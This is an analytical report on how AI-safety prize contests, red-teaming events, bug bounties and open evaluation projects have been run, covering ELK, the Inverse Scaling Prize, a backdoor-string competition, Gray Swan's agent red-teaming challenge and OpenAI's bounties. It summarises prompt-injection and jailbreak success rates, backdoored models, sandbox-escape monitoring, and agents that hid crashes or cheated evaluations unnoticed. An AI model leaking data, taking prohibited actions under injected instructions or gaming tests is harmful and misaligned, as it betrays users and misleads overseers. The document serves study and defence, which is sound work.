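Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI alignment prize because participation had fallen from round to round (*Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019). They had changed the rules slightly after the third round and given entrants until the end of the year, but this didn't help.

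In the comments under that announcement, one organiser explained that novelty had drawn many of the early entrants and that the prize offered little money or prestige. The organiser thought nobody does good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that a prize ten times larger might have attracted more entries, but mostly bad ones. Prestige, in the organiser's view, is a stronger incentive, but it depends on other people taking part, so each fall in entries makes another more likely. The organiser still thought the prize was a good way to spend money. The main drawbacks were the time it took and that running a project that wasn't growing was no fun.

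The number of entries kept falling even though the share that won rose from 15% in the first round to 40% in the last, and the average payout per entry rose more than fivefold. This gives little support to one reader's objection that falling numbers should correct themselves because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. Potential entrants may not have known how good their odds were, but they could have worked out the previous round's. Another participant suggested that about thirty newcomers had entered early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. If so, a higher overall win rate would not have brought them back.

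The other contests paid very different amounts. The next table shows the average payout per entry, including entries that won nothing, which is roughly what an entrant could expect to win.

| Contest | Entries | Winners | Share that won | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | 99 | 17 | 17% | $60,000 | $606 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | 16% (28% with mentions) | $274,000 | $1,391 |
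| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | 99 | 11 | 11% | $55,000 | $556 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | 6 | 4% | $225,000 | $1,667 |
| Backdoor competition, 2024 | 12 | 3 | 25% | $7,000 | $583 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | 42 | 7 finalists | 17% | Up to $945,000 in computing for the final, apart from any prizes | Up to $22,500, apart from any prizes |

Entries in the InnoCentive contests for industrial laboratories took roughly 43 hours on average. If an entry takes that long, $606 comes to about $14 an hour, so money can't be the main attraction for anyone with a research job. It could still matter to students, or to people who want a reason to finish something they had already begun.

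A contest's purpose should determine how it distributes prizes. Open Philanthropy wanted arguments strong enough to change its mind and put $225,000 into six large prizes. ARC wanted many people to learn how it approached problems, and said so in the rules. It paid for good ideas even if it had already considered them, and its 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. It also did not pay separately for each proposal from the same person, which removed an incentive to split one idea into several entries.

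The Inverse Scaling Prize advertised a pool of $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. The organisers awarded no grand or second prizes, but gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, one more than planned. They found that many of the tasks did not show well enough that failure would matter in the real world. This was fair, because the offer had always depended on the strength of the results, but an entrant who took the advertised pool at face value would have expected more than four times the $55,000 paid out.

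Funding can also help contestants before the deadline. Rando and colleagues gave computing grants to all five applicants, most of them undergraduates. Two of the three winning teams used the grants to prepare their entries and could not have taken part without them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. No team used up either allowance, so a lack of computing money probably didn't decide the result.

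### Giving feedback before the deadline

ARC invited entrants to email a rough outline of an idea. If it had time, it would reply with a short verdict, for example that the idea qualified, might qualify once the entrant had dealt with a particular issue, or was unlikely to lead to a qualifying entry. It also promised to try to answer every clarifying question in public, "no matter how 'dumb'". When several people sent similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants had to deal with too. This kept people from repeating one another's mistakes but made the contest harder as it went on.

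McKenzie and colleagues instead held two full rounds. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and results on other models, and could improve their tasks and enter again. The first round produced four winners from 50 submissions, and the second seven from 49. The feedback may have contributed to the rise, but second-round entrants could also learn from the published winners. Two first-round winners used the second round to improve their datasets.

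In the backdoor competition, teams could submit strings a month before the deadline and see how they scored on part of the private test. Only three teams did, and none of them went on to win. Two of the three submissions were invalid. Teams probably saw little need for early feedback because they could estimate their own scores at any time using the scoring model and a public set of 500 questions. Such feedback seems worth an organiser's effort when it gives entrants information they can't work out themselves.

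An early round can also reveal the organiser's mistakes. The semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge accepted a repair only if the same team had also found an input that triggered the flaw, which penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organisers changed this rule for the final, so that repairs were tested against the triggering inputs from all the teams. They then held three unscored practice rounds with the finalists so that both sides could fix problems.

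### Judging

In *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and expected to have made plenty of mistakes that it had no time to correct. The prize amounts seem consistent with uneven judging. The first 30 proposals earned $70,000, an average of $2,333 each, which leaves $204,000 for the other 167, an average of $1,222 each. Changing standards may explain part of the fall, but so may the growing list of counterexamples, or a tendency for the best-informed people to enter early.

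ARC handled a conflict of interest well. It publicly announced that proposals from Holden Karnofsky, a member of its board, deserved $15,000, but it didn't pay him.

Schukraft says that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners for the AI Worldviews Contest. The judges rewarded some entries whose conclusions they disagreed with, because clear arguments are easier for others to respond to. This is sensible for a contest about opinions, but it makes a win weak evidence that an argument is right. When judging is this noisy, extra entries add little, and organisers can expect them anyway now that language models can write plausible ones.

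Automated checks reduce the work of review but don't remove it. Zhang and colleagues later gave the planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to a simpler repair agent from the winning team. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Reviewing each agent's repairs took a person-week. An organiser who pays for software should budget for experts to read the winning code, even when the tests look thorough.

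### Publishing results that may not last

Organisers have usually published more than a list of winners. ARC sorted about 90% of the ELK proposals into families and explained how each one fails. McKenzie and colleagues released the winning datasets under an open licence, and Rando and colleagues released their backdoored models. One organiser of the AI Alignment Prize, however, promised to write up the lessons within a month, and a reader who later couldn't find the piece asked whether it had ever appeared.

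The Inverse Scaling Prize shows how soon a contest result can go out of date. One winning task, called Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. The model sees ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then has to judge a bad bet that happened to win. Small models guess and score about 50%. Larger models infer from the examples that winning means the decision was right, so they score worse than chance.

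*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on all eleven winning tasks. The largest had taken about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six others, including Hindsight Neglect, it fell and then rose again, and on the remaining one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier, misleading task. In their account, small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the misleading one, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. They didn't test this explanation directly and called it speculative.

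On several of the six "U-shaped" tasks, the recovery was only partial, and the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, or did worse. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about three of the tasks. They also observed the opposite change on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, where some models improved with size and then got worse. However, on the four tasks where PaLM still declined steadily, that pattern disappeared when the prompt included a single worked example.

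The private models could not have prevented this. They protected the contest against tasks that exploited some quirk of GPT-3, but even the largest had taken less than twice as much computation to train as GPT-3, so testing on them couldn't show what happens on a model trained with several times more. Wei and colleagues published their findings before McKenzie and colleagues published their paper on the contest. The datasets still helped researchers discover that such trends can reverse. To win, a task had to show larger models doing worse, but for most of the winning tasks this held only up to the size of the models available at the time. An organiser who rewards a claim about current models could set aside some money to retest the winners on the next generation.

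### What organisers got for their trouble

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the ELK proposals, and several contained a trick, perspective or counterexample that was new to it. But it admitted that most explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would resemble one another. The contest therefore produced far fewer new ideas than one might expect from 197 proposals. ARC describes a counterexample to each family of winning proposals, so none of them solved the problem.

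ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. For that aim, the similarity between proposals is less disappointing, because someone who independently arrives at ARC's own ideas has probably understood the problem. The proper test would be how many entrants went on to do alignment research they would not otherwise have done. The results post came out too soon after the contest for this to be known, so an organiser with the same aim would need to contact entrants again a year or two later.

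Commenters on the AI Alignment Prize differed on whether it led to work that would not have been done otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy, who won first prize in the third round for an essay on her research agenda, thought she would probably not have written it without the prize, or would have written it much later. Another winner had developed his idea in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week, while studying and working on something else. One reader stopped paying attention to the prize because most of the winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway.

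One commenter made a reasonable case for paying such people for a while, arguing that newcomers need to see prizes arrive reliably before they'll spend six months developing an idea, so a contest should run for more than a year, with future rounds promised in advance. The AI Alignment Prize was not a test of this, because it stopped after about a year and its organisers announced only one round at a time. One organiser instead concluded from the discussion that beginners need steady, gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better than a competition.

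Open Philanthropy found the best recent challenge to its views outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the results of a forecasting tournament that had ended five months before the contest opened. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, though it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The prize can't have prompted the work, but it would help readers of the contest results find it. An organiser who mainly wants good arguments should perhaps accept nominations of existing work as well as new entries.

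Rando and colleagues are the most doubtful of the organisers. They write that security competitions take a lot of time and often bring little reward to the organisers or the field. They are unsure whether the findings do much to advance frontier research, and ask whether a better format might exist. They are more confident that entrants benefit. All three winning teams attended the conference that hosted the competition, two of them on travel grants, and participants valued the chance to meet other researchers.

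The AI Cyber Challenge had far more money and more than 100 collaborating organisations, and its results were immediately useful. Besides the planted flaws, the finalists' systems found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten open-source projects and repaired twelve of them. The finalists' code is also becoming public.

The ranking is harder to learn from. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably the systems kept running. One challenge, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have crashed two of the leading systems. Around half the planted flaws could be found with a single standard technique, and a system that applied such techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. Zhang and colleagues include organisers and members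 of three finalist teams, including the winner, so they had unusually good access. They still often couldn't tell whether a system had failed at a task or stopped working, because the organisers had designed the logs for scoring and monitoring.

They recommend that future organisers record enough to explain failures afterwards and enter a simple system of their own as a baseline. Small contests can include baselines too. Rando and colleagues scored the models on the test questions with no added string (12.0) and with the backdoors they had planted (−37.7), where a lower score means more harmful answers. The winning team's strings scored −33.4, reproducing about 91% of the backdoors' effect, while another team's strings were slightly less effective than adding nothing.

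## Running public tests, bounties and red-teaming events

A public test pays people to show that a system fails, rather than for the best answer to a problem, as a prize contest does. The organiser of a public test has to decide which systems people may attack, which behaviours count as failures, who may enter, what a finding earns, who judges it and how it is reported to the developer.

Software companies have long paid independent hackers who report security flaws. A 2020 proposal extended the idea to bias and safety problems in AI systems, because outsiders had little incentive to report these and no formal way to do so. In a 2023 report, the research organisation Rethink Priorities thought the proposal worth trying, with each programme costing $50,000 to $500,000. It expected safety bounties to work less well than security bounties because developers find it harder to fix a model's behaviour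 quickly than to fix a security flaw.

### A contest without a target

OpenAI had already run a small trial, the *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*, in December 2022. Its rules let almost any adult with a ChatGPT account report harmful or untruthful outputs. Three OpenAI employees then had a month to score the entries, giving equal weight to whether the feedback improved OpenAI's understanding of risks in ordinary use, whether it was new, and whether it suggested ways to gather feedback from more kinds of people. Up to twenty winners would each get $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models, for a total of up to $10,000.

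OpenAI received 1,500 entries, about 50 for each day of judging, and awarded all twenty prizes. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher felt that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed how OpenAI had set up the contest, and in future would ask each entrant for several examples of one specific issue.

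The rules support this verdict. A third of the score had nothing to do with finding a flaw, and "harmful or untruthful" was too broad to give testers much guidance on where to look. Ten related bad outputs would also give a developer more to investigate than a single one, which may be a fluke. The credit averaged less than $7 per entry, so skilled testers had little reason to spend long on it. Still, the verdict is one person's, and OpenAI did not publish the entries.

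### Letting anyone take part

The 2023 DEF CON event showed that public red teaming could attract many participants, but someone has to judge their reports. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a later event in the series, GRT2, from the perspective of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops models. The workload of judging reports was one of the six main difficulties for the institute and its partners. The event also had ombudspeople, who helped entrants discuss their reports with the institute. Small bounties could use ombudspeople too, since a developer who judges complaints about its own model has an obvious interest in rejecting them.

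*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises by the non-profit Humane Intelligence. They were meant to correct for two weaknesses of in-house testing, where the testers are often too alike and tend to use the developer's own categories of harm.

The exercise with the most open enrolment took place online in September and October 2024 as part of ARIA, a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. The exercise tested three language models. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get facts wrong or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. These scenarios suited a general audience because anyone can recognise a spoiler and a successful attack does no harm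 if it becomes public, but attacks that harmless could reveal little about serious misuse.

Humane Intelligence also used the online exercise to select people for a harder one. It chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a security conference in October 2024, where two teams tested office software from four developers. They looked for failures in six categories of risk and assessed how useful the categories were as a guide. Choosing people by their scores seems better than choosing them by their CVs, at least when the organiser wants to find talented people it doesn't already know about.

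In the third exercise, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024 to test models for bias across nine countries and languages. Non-specialists probably have the most to offer in this kind of test, since a native speaker may notice a local stereotype that a developer's staff would miss. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced useful data for building benchmarks, and that the Singapore government is following up on the gaps it identified.

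They conclude that such exercises deliver meaningful results and could work in many countries. But they don't report how many failures the exercises found or compare the results with what in-house testers found, and several of them worked for the organisations that ran the exercises. The argument for open enrolment therefore rests more on its design than on demonstrated findings.

### Attacking AI agents for prizes

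*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of AISI and the security company Gray Swan, describes a much larger and better-documented contest, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending emails or making payments. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined after it had started, and Gray Swan announced at the time that their money had raised the prize pool to about $170,000. The final figure was $171,800.

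The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of simulated tools, a goal for the entrant and criteria for success. The entrant might have to make the agent leak confidential information, adopt a goal that overrode its rules, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. The organisers released new scenarios in four weekly waves. Entrants attacked 22 models, some of them unreleased, from eight companies, without knowing which model they were facing.

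The contest had several leaderboards with cash prizes, including ones for the total number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. An automated judge assessed each attempt, and entrants could appeal to human experts at AISI. People could hardly have judged every attempt, because there were 60,000 a day on average. The appeals probably corrected only successful attacks that had been wrongly rejected, since entrants had no reason to appeal against successes they hadn't earned. The organisers later filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge before reusing them in a benchmark.

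Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and the prize money came to less than $3 per success. Entrants broke every model repeatedly, on all the target behaviours. The percentages in the table are higher because they give success as a share of sessions rather than attempts. A direct attack goes through the chat with the agent, and an indirect one hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page.

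| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopted a conflicting goal | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Overall | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks were almost five times as successful as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as successful at causing prohibited actions. These ratios are rough, because entrants chose where to spend their effort. But the gap is large enough that an organiser who tests agents only through the chat window would probably miss most of the problem.

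Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks best. More capable models were not much more resistant. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses.

The 62,000 successes don't represent 62,000 separate flaws, because the same attack can work for many requests. When the organisers tried one attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, changing only the request, it worked on 58% of all the behaviours. A leaderboard that counts successes rewards people for repeating such an attack. Prizes for breaking a model first counter that incentive, and an organiser who wants variety could also group similar attacks and pay once for each group.

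The benchmark gives a better idea of how widespread the failures were. The organisers took up to five good attacks for each of the 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 behaviours. They ended up with 4,700 attacks, so at least 940 combinations must have produced one or more. They then ran the attacks on 19 models. One attack per behaviour caused failures on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten caused failures on nearly all of them for most models. The results are more informative for models that hadn't taken part in the contest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because high rates are unsurprising for models that had already failed there.

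### Keeping testers interested

Attacks go out of date as developers respond to them, so Gray Swan has turned the contest into a series. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up limited to indirect attacks, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. This is close to the earlier rate, but it isn't evidence that models had stopped improving, because the tasks, models and participants had all changed. Dziemian and colleagues published the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a family of open-weights models, but not on any closed model.

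NIST's AI centre took part in that study, and NIST describes such contests as a unique way to find out how secure current systems are under attack. Developers seem to agree. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a $300,000 contest with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

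Finding people to attack models has become harder, though. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of work.

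Gray Swan offers training certificates, beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, and invitations for top performers to join paid testing work. Small payments might also help newcomers, but under the rules of a 2025 contest, Gray Swan paid people only once their total winnings passed $100 and carried smaller sums over to later contests. This reduces administrative work, but a beginner's first success may bring no money for months.

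The contest also has rules on supervision, because an agent under test may do things nobody intended. A human entrant must direct each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. The company also checks whether agents can escape its simulated environments, and watches for signs that one has. Models in the public contests always have their safeguards on. Tests without safeguards take place in private, with vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

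### How instructions change the findings

Testers look for what the organiser asks them to find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure this effect. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. The instructions for one exercise were simply to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories.

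The experiment used five real sets of instructions, written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and described each harm at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific case, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and sent them to five open-weights models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

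| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the influence of the instructions from that of the system under attack. A typical change of system multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. If attacks succeed 17% of the time, these changes would raise the rate to about 21% and 20%. The choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of system, but neither effect was huge. All the factors in the statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

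The evidence on examples and definitions is the weakest because each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so some other difference between the texts may have caused the gap. The advantage of specific over intermediate detail came entirely from psychological harm, where success rose from 16.0% to 22.7%. For the other two harms, success fell as the instructions became more detailed. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as attacker and then as target.

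No people took part, so it's unclear whether human testers would react the same way. This matters most for definitions of harm, which seem to reduce the number of successful attacks but which organisers need to judge and pay fairly. The organiser of a contest the size of Gray Swan's could easily test this by randomly giving entrants one of two sets of instructions. Until someone does, organisers should at least publish their instructions with the results. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model did well because it is safe or because the instructions didn't direct testers to its weaknesses.

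### Asking outsiders what a system can do

Some tests measure what an AI system can do rather than whether it misbehaves. Getting a system to show the most it can do on a task is called elicitation, and an evaluator who does it badly will underestimate the system. For example, Meta reported that models succeeded at 5% of a certain kind of hacking task, and Google's Project Zero team raised this to 100% with simple changes to the software around the model. Petrov and Volkov (2025) give this example in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, which describes an attempt by their organisation, Palisade Research, to have outsiders do the elicitation.

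Palisade invited people to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions alongside human teams. In each challenge, a team has to break a system's security to find a hidden piece of text. This makes judging trivial, and the human teams provide a baseline for the agents.

The first competition, in March 2025, had 20 challenges and lasted 48 hours. Palisade chose challenges that agents could tackle without connecting to other machines, and set the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half. The best AI entrant solved 19 challenges and came 20th out of 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 5%. But most teams solved nothing, and among the 158 that solved at least one challenge, 20th place is only in the top 13%.

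A week later, the same agent entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual competition with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. It solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov call this the top 10%, though it is actually the top 10.6%, or about the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge. They estimate that agents at the time could solve half of the challenges that took a typical human participant about an hour.

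Petrov and Volkov credit the first result to crowdsourcing, but their own data make this doubtful. Palisade also entered an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, which solved 19 challenges and finished one place behind the best outsider. Cyber Apocalypse provides better evidence for crowdsourcing, since the outside team solved 20 challenges there and Palisade's best agent solved five. Palisade hadn't built its agents to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A better-prepared in-house team might have closed much of the gap, but outside entrants can expose such poor preparation.

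The prize pool for the first competition was only $7,500, largely because entrants did most of the work at their own expense. The winning team spent about 500 hours on its agent and solved 19 challenges, but another entrant solved as many after spending 17 hours. The extra work made little difference because the test was too easy for the best agents.

Palisade expected companies that build hacking agents to enter for the publicity, but none of the nine it invited accepted. It also invited three researchers and two frontier labs, and one researcher and one lab joined. One company and three individuals got in touch without a personal invitation, so open publicity attracted more entrants than targeted invitations did.

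### What labs pay for

For products that keep changing, a standing bounty makes more sense than a one-off event. OpenAI's programmes show how much the terms can vary within one company. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the broadest terms. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* and a later notice, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026), give the terms for biology, and the later notice made that programme permanent. A news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, gives the safety programme's top payment, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) gives the security figures.

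| Programme | What earns a payment | Who may take part | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, from March 2026 | Hijacking a user's agent, exposing OpenAI's proprietary information, getting round account controls, or other plausible and material harm | The public | $7,500 |
| Biology, from April 2026 | One prompt that gets a model to answer all five test questions on biosafety without triggering moderation | Vetted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
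| Security, revised in November 2026 | Ordinary software vulnerabilities | Independent researchers | $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses |

The safety programme avoids the vagueness of the ChatGPT contest. A hijacking must work at least half the time, which makes reports easy to check and rules out flukes. The threshold also excludes attacks that could do real damage. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and an attacker can often keep trying. OpenAI will consider flaws outside the listed categories case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

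OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope and instead runs private campaigns for particular harms, such as the biology programme. That programme has a very clear winning condition, and its reward is well above the $15,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak in 2024.

Security flaws still pay far more than most safety flaws. A critical vulnerability in a core product can earn a base payment of $30,000, four times the top safety payment, and exceptional ones earn more. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes the $172,000 in its title as an illustration, not a sum that anyone has received. People who can do both kinds of work will probably favour security. The payments may differ partly because OpenAI can usually repair a software flaw once it knows about it, which is why Rethink Priorities expected less from safety bounties.

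Higher rewards also attract poor reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of unreliable submissions, many written with AI. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for demonstrations its engineers can reproduce. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort incoming reports together and pass them between their two programmes, so an outsider doesn't lose a payment by choosing the wrong form.

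The public can learn little about what the biology programme has found. The non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, which is reasonable for working jailbreaks on such a subject. But when OpenAI announced in July that it was doubling the reward, it didn't say whether anyone had won. It may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded or because it had too few good applicants, and these explanations have very different implications for the model's safety. OpenAI could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the number of successful jailbreaks without helping an attacker.

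## Building shared tools and research in the open

In an open-source project, an outsider who finds a flaw can write the fix and ask the project to adopt it, whereas someone who reports a flaw through a bounty has to wait for the developer to fix it.

Most open projects accept outside contributions in the same way. The code is kept in a public repository, which stores every past version online. The maintainers, who control the official copy, post bugs and small starter tasks as "issues". A newcomer copies the repository, makes a change and opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the official copy. Automated tests check whether the change has broken anything. A maintainer then reads the change and accepts it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

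A licence sets out what everyone may do with the code. AISI published Inspect, its software for testing models, under the permissive MIT licence so that people anywhere could run their own tests, according to *Inspect*, a profile of the project by the EU's Interoperable Europe. Some projects also require contributors to sign a licence agreement. EleutherAI, a research group, requires this of first-time contributors to its testing toolkit, the LM Evaluation Harness.

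### From proposal to merge

Inspect Evals is a community collection of evaluations (tests of what models can do or how they behave) that run on Inspect. AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the London organisation Arcadia Impact created it. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples and officially launched that November. For its first two years, contributors submitted the full code of each evaluation, usually a version of one that somebody else had published.

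Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* how Arcadia organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, its scoring and how to verify it. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began. Volunteers then worked in pairs, checking each other's code, and submitted a final pull request with a report of the results. People outside the cohorts could pick up an issue and get help from the maintainers.

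The main check was whether a frontier model's score on the new version came within 5% of the published score. Volunteers often ran only a random sample, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the questions. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the original researchers hadn't published their exact settings.

Chance alone could also explain many of the failures. Suppose 5% means five percentage points and a model's true score is 50%. On 100 random questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five points, so a perfect copy would fail the check about 32% of the time. A copy with a fault that raised scores by five points would pass about 48% of the time. With 400 questions, a perfect copy would fail about 5% of the time.

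Repeating the same questions makes a model's score more precise only up to a point. If a model answers each question K times, random variation in its answers contributes E[σ²]/K to the variance per question, where E[σ²] is the average variance of repeated answers to one question. Differences between questions contribute a second term, which doesn't shrink as K grows. Abbas and colleagues recommend increasing K until the first term is much smaller than the second. For example, if the terms are 0.10 and 0.15 when K = 1, the standard error with 100 questions is 5.0 points for one run, 4.1 for five and 4.0 for ten. At that stage, a volunteer with money left should spend it on more questions.

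On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and the software that one needed could conflict with what another needed. Thorough quality checks had also made contributing too slow. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and add it to a register. For a student who has written a test of whether AI agents leak passwords, the steps would be:

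1. The student publishes the code, lists Inspect among the software it requires, and marks each test with a standard label.
2. In a copy of the Inspect Evals repository, the student adds a short file that describes the evaluation and points to one exact version of the code. A script checks the file and generates a documentation page.
3. The student opens a pull request. Automated checks confirm that the file has the right format, the repository is public, the version exists and no other evaluation has the same name. Nobody can waive these checks.
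4. Anthropic's model Claude reads the code. It checks that the tests look runnable and match their description, and looks for dangers such as theft of passwords. A maintainer can waive its objections, and the student can appeal to the maintainers.
5. A reviewer contacts the people listed as responsible for the evaluation, then merges the entry.

Users of Inspect Evals then get the exact version that the student registered. If the student later changes the code, the register keeps pointing to the old version until another pull request updates it, so no one can swap in something harmful after approval.

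The new route is much more open to unknown outsiders. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* prioritizes established evaluations from credible sources, with a published score for at least one frontier model. It generally excludes an evaluation that an individual designed and nobody else has published or adopted. These preferences no longer determine which evaluations can join the register, so users have to judge quality themselves. The maintainers plan to help by showing which standards each entry meets.

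Fixes to the older evaluations still go through code review. A contributor opens an issue, adds tests for the change, runs the evaluation on a few examples, and raises the evaluation's version number if scores might change. Maintainers aim to respond within a couple of days. AI agents may write the code, but contributors must review and test it and answer human reviewers' comments themselves. This last rule seems worth copying because it stops contributors from using up maintainers' time without spending any of their own.

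Inspect has had more than 240 contributors since May 2024, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The total includes people who contributed once and left, so it doesn't show how many are still active. Adoption by other testing organisations is stronger evidence that the project works. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo cited Inspect's secure environments for agents and its interpretability tools, which help researchers examine what happens inside a model. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code to it.

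### Paying for maintenance

More contributors mean more work for maintainers. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact, which managed Inspect Evals under contract to AISI, appealed to donors for $50,000 to cover the next three months. In the appeal, titled *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia says it had asked AISI to fund three full-time posts and received enough for 1.2. It needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most contributors on schedule, and expected to have fewer than 45.

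Several donors provided the money. One of them, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Arcadia Impact also asked users what was wrong and got detailed replies from eight staff at AISI and its US counterpart. Some evaluations crashed. Others appeared to work, but a badly configured tool lowered the scores or a model cheated unnoticed. Users who didn't trust an evaluation ran their own checks, often repeating work that others had done, which is a typical sign that people are using a shared tool without adding to it. An update to software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, also stopped some evaluations from working, even though nobody had changed the evaluations.

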